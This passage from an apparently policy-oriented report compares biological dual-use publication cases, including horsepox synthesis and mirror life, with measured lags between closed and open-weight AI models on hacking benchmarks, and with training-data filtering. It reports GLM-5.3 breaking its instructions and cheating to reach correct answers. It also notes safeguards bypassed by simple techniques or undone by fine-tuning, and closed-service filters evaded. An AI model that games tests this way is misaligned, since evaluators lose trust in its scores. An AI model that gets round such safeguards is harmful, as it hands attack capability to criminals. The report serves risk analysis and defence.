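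### The botulinum toxin of 2013

Botulinum toxin causes botulism, which doctors treat with antitoxins, antibodies that neutralise the toxin. In 2013 scientists in California reported a new type of the toxin from a baby with botulism. Antitoxins against the seven known types did not work in their tests. The scientists asked to publish without the toxin's genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed.

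The restriction was modest and had a sensible end point, since the reason for secrecy would disappear once someone had a treatment. But the people most likely to develop one needed the sequence or the bacterium, and very few had either. Lewis and colleagues think the secrecy probably slowed the search for a countermeasure.

It also delayed the discovery that the alarm was exaggerated. When the Californian scientists shared the bacterium, other laboratories found that existing antitoxins did neutralise the toxin. Those laboratories published the genome in late 2014 and the antitoxin results in 2015. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* later confirmed that antitoxin against type A, one of the seven familiar types, works. However, existing antitoxins neutralise the new toxin much less efficiently than they do the familiar ones, according to *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*.

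Paul Keim, who had chaired the NSABB during the bird flu dispute, wrote in a commentary on the later findings that scientists have a duty to let others work on countermeasures. His complaint is fair, but the secrecy seems to have done little harm here. It lasted little more than a year, and there is no record of a patient dying because of the missing research. The time other laboratories took to replicate the work is also a poor guide to how long an attacker would have needed, because those laboratories got the bacterium from its discoverers, while an attacker would have had to find it in nature or steal it.

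A better plan would have been to send samples to a few specialist laboratories before the paper appeared. This would have been much easier than the worldwide sharing system the NSABB wanted for the flu papers, because few laboratories study botulinum toxin and governments already regulate many of them. The case supports giving defenders early access, but it is a weak argument for giving everyone the sequence.

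### Horsepox and the claim that it was bound to happen

Smallpox now exists only in two secure stores, one in Russia and one in the United States. In January 2018 scientists at the University of Alberta reported that they had synthesised a related virus, horsepox, which was probably extinct. Horsepox doesn't make people ill. But Noyce and Evans (2018) acknowledge in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that a method for producing horsepox could also produce smallpox.

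Noyce and Evans, who synthesized horsepox, present their result as a demonstration of what modern biology had already made possible. Scientists had rebuilt poliovirus in 2002, and the horsepox result showed that probably any virus can now be synthesized. Guarding the last samples of smallpox therefore no longer guarantees that the disease will stay extinct.

They are probably right about the technology, but it doesn't follow that another team was about to do the same experiment. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) put a synthetic genome several times longer than that of horsepox into a bacterium. Evans didn't tell the World Health Organization about the synthetic horsepox until six years later, although no general ban had prevented such work. The project also needed a sponsor, and Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company, paid for it as a possible step towards a new smallpox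 vaccine, according to *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus* (Imperiale, 2018). If Tonix had lost interest, finding another sponsor might have taken years.

*Science* and *Nature Communications* rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* referred it to its committee on dual-use research, which concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks and that the techniques were already known from work on other viruses. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, called the worry about smallpox valid but did not think the paper had greatly changed the likelihood that smallpox would return. He was not a neutral judge, because he had handled the paper as its academic editor.

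Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, replied that publication lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox without enough benefit to justify it. His disagreement with Thiel is partly about which readers to consider. A leading poxvirus laboratory would have learned little from the horsepox paper, but a competent biologist from another field would have learned that the project works and how one team did it.

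The vaccine was the experiment's main proposed benefit, but Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for it weak and the business case even weaker. American regulators licensed a different new smallpox vaccine the following year. His criticism also weakens the claim that the experiment was bound to happen soon, because few other companies would have paid for it if there was little money to be made from synthetic horsepox.

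*Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* points out that American oversight did not cover the work, because a company had funded it. The July 2026 policy would not stop a repeat either, because an American company could still pay a Canadian laboratory to do the work.

In the nearly nine years since publication, there has been no public sign that anyone has synthesised smallpox. Thiel would have predicted this, but, as with the bird flu papers, it doesn't rule out a small added risk.

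### Skills that a paper leaves out

Published papers leave out tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people cannot fully write down and usually learn by working beside someone who has it. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons at George Mason University, examined its role in weapons development, drawing on interviews with scientists from the former American and Soviet programmes. She argues that outsiders overestimate how quickly weapons programmes will succeed because they count the money, equipment and published science but overlook the need for stable teams and for managers who let people share what they have learned.

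The Soviet programme struggled to reproduce its own results, even with tens of thousands of staff and a great deal of money. After anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials prepared a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to take over production. They supplied it with written procedures and experienced staff, but it still needed several years to produce a working weapon.

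Secrecy added to the Soviet programme's difficulties. Because the programme violated the 1972 treaty, its managers divided the work among separate institutes and told scientists as little as they could, which made it harder for teams to learn from one another. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right about this, the treaty hindered even the country that violated it. But the Soviet Union still built biological weapons, so a lack of tacit knowledge can delay a superpower by years without stopping it.

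A small group has fewer chances to recover from mistakes. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with several trained scientists among its members, tried to make botulinum toxin and then anthrax in the early 1990s. Its releases in and around Tokyo apparently made no one ill. The cult then turned to chemical weapons, and its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands. The cult was willing to kill, could read the scientific literature and had the skill to make a nerve agent, but it still failed to make an effective biological weapon.

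Aum's failure is a real problem for the assumption that published knowledge is soon reproduced, but Aum is only one group. Its anthrax was a harmless strain of the kind that vets use in vaccines, so the cult may have lacked the right material as much as the skill. It was also badly run. Even if half of all such groups would succeed, a single case would have an even chance of being a failure.

#### Buying the skill instead

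Both programmes date from a time when attackers had to do nearly everything themselves. Today companies sell made-to-order DNA, kits for common procedures and contract research, and some run automated laboratories that customers control over the internet. Each of these replaces some work that once took a person months or years to learn.

The synthesis of horsepox virus is the usual example of how easy such work has become. A World Health Organization committee reported that the project had not required exceptional skill, much money or much time. But David Evans, who led it, had worked on poxviruses for decades, and experts easily underestimate skills they use every day. It would be more informative to know how a team of ordinary biologists would have fared.

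AI may supply some of the missing experience. On the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), which consists of troubleshooting questions of the kind virologists normally answer from experience, OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94% of the experts who took it. But a novice given correct advice may still be unable to carry it out. The research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to practise basic laboratory tasks, half with help from mid-2025 models and half with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group. Those models are now well behind the frontier, and current ones might help more.

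Lewis and colleagues warn that information can become more dangerous over time, for example when a technique it depends on becomes cheap. If suppliers and AI models make up for missing skill, they shorten the time until readers can use the methods in every dangerous paper already in print. An editor who published a method in 2001 because few readers could use it cannot take it back now that more can. Anyone deciding whether to publish therefore has to allow for the skills and tools of future readers, which nobody is good at forecasting.

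### Mirror life, which nobody can build yet

In each of these cases, someone had already done the experiment or was trying to. Mirror life is different because the restraint began before anyone could create it.

Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. Scientists can make some of the reversed molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of reversed molecules.

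In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, to design and build mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that many of the researchers who attended a foundation meeting on the subject that year had changed their minds about building them by 2024.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues warned that mirror bacteria could evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. Viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many other predators might be unable to consume them. In the worst case, mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal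 infections in a large share of species. Some of the researchers had had the long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria, and most of the group had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

They recommended that nobody create a mirror organism, even one with built-in safeguards, unless there was compelling evidence that it would be safe. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a full set of mirror genes or proteins. They proposed no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, and thought most work on non-mirror synthetic cells should continue.

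#### Why the objection is weaker here

Adamala and colleagues judged that mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer and one of the 38, put the cost at about $500 million in an interview with Stanford University (2024), and said nobody had yet organised such an effort. Most later estimates range from 10 to 30 years. These could be too long if AI helps design the missing parts, as some experts expect. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that current models have little data on mirror molecules to learn from.

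A project that expensive needs a strong reason, and there doesn't seem to be one. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* says that the path to mirror bacteria "is not inevitable", because interest is purely academic and chemists can already make mirror molecules for medicine without a living cell. If JCVI is right, mirror bacteria lack the kind of payoff that Barnett and colleagues think makes a technology hard to stop. This limits the comparison with AI, because an AI model that finds software flaws is valuable to nearly everyone who owns software.

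If a careful laboratory built a mirror bacterium to get ahead of careless ones, it would shorten the time others needed to replicate the work and would not make the world safer. Others could copy its methods, and Adamala and colleagues think that removing the safeguards from an existing mirror bacterium would be comparatively easy.

Delay also helps in a different way when there is no adequate defence. Adamala and colleagues think mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some places but could not stop a worldwide spread. A head start would therefore do very little to help defenders, and the main benefit of delay would be more time without the organism.

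Restrictions can be very valuable even if someone eventually builds mirror bacteria. Suppose that, once mirror bacteria are feasible, the chance that someone builds one is 2% each year, and that restrictions could cut this to 0.5% (both figures are invented). Over 30 years, the chance would fall from 45% to 14%. Over 1,000 years, it would exceed 99% either way. So "someone will build it eventually" could be true with or without restrictions, even though restrictions would make it much less likely to happen in the lifetimes of most people now alive.

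#### The response since 2024

By mid-2026 no known research groups were working to create a mirror organism, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). However, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. Both reports can be true, since a laboratory can have a long-term goal without working on it, but nobody has an inspection system that could show whether a laboratory with that goal is working on it.

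The response has mostly been meetings and recommendations. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board found that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so a wider range of people might try.

In July 2026 the U.S. government went further and barred federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms, in a footnote to its policy on high-risk research. One of those agencies had been funding it seven years earlier. There is still no treaty, and the policy's gaps on private and foreign funding apply here too.

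Kalra and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, want the United States to commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so. They are right to reject the usual reasoning of an arms race, because a country gains no protection from a rival's mirror bacterium by making its own. They also recommend working with China from the start and avoiding secrecy, which they consider infeasible and likely to make rivals suspicious.

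Lewis and colleagues note that American alarm about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin a biological weapons programme, so a public warning about mirror life may also attract people who want to cause harm. But anyone who reads the warning today would need hundreds of millions of dollars and a decade or more of research to act on it. Publicity would have been much more dangerous if scientists had waited until mirror life was nearly feasible.

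#### Disagreement about the danger and the line

Some scientists doubt the danger of mirror bacteria. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also argues that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria, and expects drug-resistant natural germs to be the greater threat. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reported that Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, thought mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones and the alarm was premature.

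Nobody can settle how dangerous mirror bacteria would be by building one and watching what it does. *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop whose participants held a wide range of views on the threat and noted that much of the evidence needed to assess it was missing. Researchers can safely study how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, and some funders now pay for this work, but the results will leave a good deal of uncertainty about whole organisms.

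If Perrin and Ellington are right, a ban on mirror bacteria themselves would still sacrifice little, because few people can think of a use for them. The losses would come from restricting earlier steps. The most disputed step is making a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that assembles proteins in every cell. Some scientists want to stop there, while others see the ribosome as a useful tool that is still far from a living cell.

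Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, is the most prominent opponent of broad limits. He made his case in the *Nature* article *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025). According to the blog post *Mirror Life*, he argues that a mirror ribosome would probably speed up drug discovery greatly, and that halting research now would be like banning alternating current before electrification. His objection matters because a voluntary limit needs the agreement of the laboratories closest to crossing it.

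Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 and the founder of a company that works on mirror proteins, replies that a line drawn just before the final step leaves no margin if someone slightly oversteps it. He is right, but a wide margin means giving up useful research to protect against something that may be decades away. The past two years of restraint have hardly tested whether scientists are willing to do that, because they could not have built it anyway.

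### The cases side by side

| Case | What was restricted | How long until others had it | What defenders did meanwhile | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox, 2001 | Nothing | Less than three years | Tested treatments and worked on drugs | None |
| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | The genetic sequence | A little over a year, with samples from the discoverers | Tested existing antitoxins once they had samples | None |
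| Horsepox, 2018 | Nothing | No known synthesis of smallpox so far | Developed other vaccines and drugs | None |
| Soviet programme | All biological weapons, under the 1972 treaty | Several years to repeat its own anthrax production at a new plant | Little, because few outsiders knew its scale | At least 66 deaths in the 1979 leak |
| Aum Shinrikyo, early 1990s | Little of the published science | Never, before police broke up the group | Little, because they did not know of the attempts | None from its biological weapons |
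| Mirror life, from 2024 | US federal funding, and work that scientists gave up voluntarily | Nobody has it; estimates run from 10 to 30 years | Began to study immune responses and discuss limits | None |

### Cases that left no record

The table can't show how often restriction succeeds, because most cases of successful secrecy are missing from it. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and possibly dangerous result, threw out their virus stocks and told nobody. If 20 laboratories made such discoveries, and 15 destroyed the virus and kept quiet while five published, a historian would find only the five papers and conclude that scientists always publish.

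Failed attempts at replication are just as easy to miss. Aum's biological work is well documented only because the subway attack led to arrests and trials. A similar group that failed, ran out of money and disbanded would probably have left no trace, and missing such failures makes replication look easier than it is. Successes can also stay hidden, which makes replication look harder than it is. Western governments learned how large the Soviet programme was mainly from scientists who defected, and a state that succeeded without defectors or a fatal leak could still be keeping its programme secret.

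The biological record is missing both successes and failures, so one can't assume that the hidden cases favour restriction. AI replication is much better documented. Developers announce most of their models, and independent testers can run the same tests on each, so researchers can measure, in months, at least the public part of the replication lag.

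## Measurements of how quickly AI capabilities are reproduced

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could extend an opening sentence into several plausible paragraphs. The company held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. On the day of the announcement it published a version less than a tenth of that size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

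Others had replicated GPT-2 by then. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had trained a model as large as the full GPT-2 and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI, and his model turned out to be much weaker than the original. On 20 August OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published a full-sized copy that did about as well as the original on standard tests. Training it took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that many others could do the same, and that publication would help people learn to detect machine-written text.

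The forecast of replication was correct, and the lag for the general public was 189 days. It was shorter for the groups that had succeeded earlier and kept quiet. The episode is weaker evidence about a developer that publishes nothing, because OpenAI had described its method and released smaller versions for others to learn from. We also can't tell from it whether the delay prevented harm. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but that may be because GPT-2 was not very dangerous.

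### How to date a lag

Gokaslan and Cohen were copying one particular model. Developers now train many models, so analysts compare them by test scores. They find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as a given open-weight model, then count the time between the two release dates.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the newest measurement, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model's score of 337 matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The lag grows by a day each day until one does, so it is lowest when measured at a model's release.

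Other open-weight models had quite different lags at release. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 at 130 and Kimi K3 at 95. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

All of these figures measure past lags. A government deciding whether to restrict a model wants to know how long others will take to match today's best, which nobody can measure until it has happened. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and no open-weight model had reached that level. Past lags are a guide to when one will only if the pace stays roughly the same. Jamie Dborin, a founder of an AI company, predicted a specific date in the title of a blog post on the shrinking gap, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. On that date, Raschka measured the gap at 93 days.

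### Why the figures disagree

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a general index of capability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses this index to compare the best open-weight and closed models since January 2026. The average lag was four months. Epoch AI's estimate in October 2025 was three months.

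A small difference in score can change a single model's measured lag by months. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, which puts Kimi nearly six months behind. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 147.3. If Kimi had scored one point lower, it would have matched only o3, and its lag would have been more than nine months. The uncertainty interval around Kimi's score is more than nine points wide. Uren's release dates suggested a lag of about two months for the same model, but only on structured security tasks. An average over several models is more trustworthy than any of these single-model estimates.

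The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks compared when closed and open-weight models first passed each score level, usually in steps of five percentage points. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The likely reason is overfitting, since developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, or keep adjusting a model until its scores on familiar tests rise, and neither improves its performance on new tasks as much. If so, the longer lag better reflects the gap in practical work. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, judges in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that they have always been six to 18 months behind.

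Private tests, however, can make the lag look longer than it is. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Some closed developers have also had access to part of the supposedly private material.

#### Security tests

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen of the tasks were suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight usually required an expert. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best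 closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind the best closed models.

AISI also tested the models on simulated computer networks. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps in sequence across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the security knowledge for the next step.

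AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched a closed model from February on security and one from December 2025 overall. The lag was therefore shorter on security than overall, whereas Epoch has found the reverse. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. The results probably differ partly because the tests count different skills as security. Epoch AI built its security index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. AISI's short tasks cover a wider range of skills, some of them much easier.

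| Published | Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index | 3 |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | General index | 4 |
| 2026 | Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Public questions | 4–6 |
| 2026 | Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Private questions | 8–10 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, security | about 4 |
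| July 2026 | AISI | Short security tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, security index | 6–7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

The measurements disagree on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found a narrowing lag on security, Epoch's general figure rose by a month, and the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag had been growing since DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025. These could all be right, because they concern different skills and periods. But someone could cite them selectively to argue that the lag is vanishing or that it is safely stable.

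The true lags are probably somewhat longer than the table suggests because, as Raschka points out, closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Open-weight developers have private models too, but they have less reason to hold back a model they intend to give away.

### A rival laboratory and everyone else

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. AISI counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. OpenAI could hardly have copied a model in 16 days when the public couldn't use it, so it must already have been close to matching it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that by late June OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating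 Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

The lag between the leading American laboratories can therefore be a matter of weeks. This is good evidence for the view of Barnett and colleagues that inventions arrive when their prerequisites do. But a second closed model does not make the capability available to everyone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both companies require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. One government can also regulate both companies, much as one decision at the NIH could have delayed both bird flu teams.

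People who depend on open-weight models had to wait longer. In July, shortly before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, AISI and CAISI tested the model on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models averaged 20 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

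AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on the American models, so the gap measures what the models can do, not what a customer could get from them. Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The results were preliminary, though, and the estimate of Kimi's overall security skill came from ExploitBench alone. On Raschka's general index, the same model was only about three months behind, so a general lag can be a very poor measure of the lag in a particular dangerous skill. The same applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot trained on data with cyberattack material removed.

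#### GLM-5.3

The July result was soon out of date. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). On CyberGym, another security benchmark, it scored 84.5%, slightly more than Mythos 5.

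Open-weight models appear to have caught up on CyberGym, but they still trail on other tests. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored well below the 76% that leading American models had averaged in July. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), but still behind the leaders. In separate tests, Irregular also caught the model breaking its instructions, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. If a benchmark gives credit for answers reached by cheating, the score overstates the model's skill and understates how far it trails the leaders.

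*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by five Anthropic researchers, reports that GLM-5.3 is strong at building complete exploits without human help, an ability Anthropic had first reported in Mythos Preview. By this measure, public weights followed Anthropic's announcement by a little under five months. The researchers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in at least 64% of attempts with simple techniques. Anthropic sells competing models and has an interest in this conclusion, but CAISI had already ranked GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model strongest at hacking.

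This five-month lag is unusual because Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, but its length is typical. It doesn't show how long replication takes when the original is withheld, because GPT-5.5 was on sale for most of that time. Nobody knows how long Z.ai would have needed if OpenAI had held back its model too.

### Copying a model by questioning it

A developer can distil a closed model without its weights by training on the model's answers to a very large number of questions. Those answers contain much of what the original developer paid to discover, such as which approach to a hard programming problem works. Collecting them may require only a large number of customer accounts.

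Besides the White House's accusation about Kimi K3, there is a suggestion from the security company Graphistry that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) presents this suggestion as unproven and reports that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

If developers reproduce capabilities mainly through distillation, a closed developer's filters should slow the spread of whatever they block. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers this as an explanation for Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced attacks, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and general knowledge but few exploits. A model trained on them would do well on ordinary benchmarks and badly on ExploitBench, as Kimi K3 did.

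This is plausible, but Moonshot may have put little effort into hacking. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically on security tasks, and the model more than doubled its predecessor's score. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so a developer can train a model by trial and error without anyone else's answers. Filters may therefore delay a skill only until some developer decides to train for it directly. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. He also alleged that it had access to Nvidia chips covered by US export controls, which would have helped with both distillation and direct training.

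Nobody has measured what the lag would be without distillation. That would require a period in which no outsider could query the best closed models, and there hasn't been one of significant length.

### Cost and hardware

Replication gets cheaper after the first success. Gokaslan and Cohen's copy of GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, trained a model of the same size and similar quality in a day for $672. Epoch AI's estimates suggest a similar decline in the computation needed nearer the frontier. Kimi K2.5, released five and a half months after GPT-5, scored slightly lower but was trained with about an eleventh of the computation. Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-5's training computation speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

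Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task and GLM-5.2 about $6. In the comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the costs were $12.50 and 28 cents. An attacker could make more than 40 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, and the extra attempts may be worth more than a five-month advantage in skill.

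But a published file is useful only to people who can run it. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so even at one byte each it needs 320 gigabytes of fast memory, about ten times what the best gaming graphics cards have. Kimi K3 is far larger. Most people would have to rent a server or use a company that hosts the model. Such a company can keep records and turn customers away, as the developer of a closed model can, but rejected customers can go to another host.

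Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the general performance of the best models within a year. This is faster than the couple of years that Toner had in mind. The same capability therefore reaches a rival laboratory within weeks, a gang with a rented server after perhaps half a year, and a teenager with a gaming computer some months after that.

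Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This estimate compares only published models, and a state agency could secretly have a better model.

### No equivalent for biology

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this kind for dangerous biological capabilities, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment. AISI says its security results don't support conclusions about other skills, and the case of Kimi K3 shows why a general index can't substitute for a direct measurement. Epoch has measured the lag for at least one other specific skill, understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and found it to be about seven months.

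To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in virology, researchers could start by giving the Virology Capabilities Test to each new open-weight model and finding the earliest closed model that did as well. OpenAI's o3, which beat nearly all the experts on that test, came out in April 2025. By January 2026, an open-weight model had passed o3 on Epoch AI's general index. Expert-level virology advice may have been freely downloadable since then, but the general score doesn't establish this. Some developers filter biology out of their training data, which could make the lag in this field much longer than elsewhere.

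Even a good measurement would show only when AI models became able to give the advice, and that advice did not help the novices in the Active Site trial. A separate trial would be needed to show when the advice became good enough to help novices.

### Weak models that are strong enough

The same difficulty arises in computer security, where the lag measures how far one model is behind another but not how good a model an attacker needs. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used the fixes to identify the flaws and produced working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. It was six or seven months behind the frontier but still good enough for this task. Even the best closed model might not be good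 enough to attack a well-defended bank.

Average scores are also misleading when attackers can choose their victims. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in only one of ten attempts, but an attacker who tried it on 30 similar companies could expect to break into about three, and might not care which. This assumes that the companies are as badly protected as the simulation, where nobody monitors the network, failed attempts set off no alarms, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside. Many real networks would be harder to break into, but AISI's tests don't measure how much harder.

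Many criminals will take months to notice a new open-weight model, learn to run it and find a way to make money from it. Others may not need to wait for an open release, because they have bought an account on a closed service and bypassed its filters. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could have the model before any paying customer did, and no comparison of public releases would show this early access.

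## Experiments on removing dangerous knowledge from AI models

A developer can't control a model after publishing its weights, but it can control what the model learns beforehand. If the model never learned something dangerous, an attacker who downloads it has to add the missing knowledge, and researchers can measure how much work that takes. The restriction also still works if the weights are stolen, because the thief gets only what the developer trained into them.

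### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

Developers first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. Later they train it on a much smaller set of examples of how to behave, including how to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves most of the knowledge in the weights, and someone who can modify the weights can often recover it with little computation. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing safeguards added after the main training consistently fail within several hundred steps of further training, where each step is one small adjustment to the weights.

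Developers filter training data before they train the model. They search the text for documents on a dangerous subject and remove them, so that the model doesn't learn information it would later have to refuse to give. Deciding which documents to remove is hard because a vaccine paper and a paper useful to an attacker share much of their vocabulary, and a training set contains hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read.

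### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as GLM-5.3. The filters targeted what the researchers call proxy knowledge rather than actual weapons instructions. Proxy knowledge consists of facts about subjects such as virology and the history of biological weapons that are fairly harmless in themselves but closely related to what an attacker would need.

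The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, which came to 8% or 9% of the total. A milder version passed some of these documents to a small language model trained on examples labelled by experts, and restored those the model classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The researchers measured proxy knowledge with a public multiple-choice test. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also tried a harder format in which a model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, but about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. These tests are broad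 and could miss a small loss in some branch of biology that shares vocabulary with the filtered subjects.

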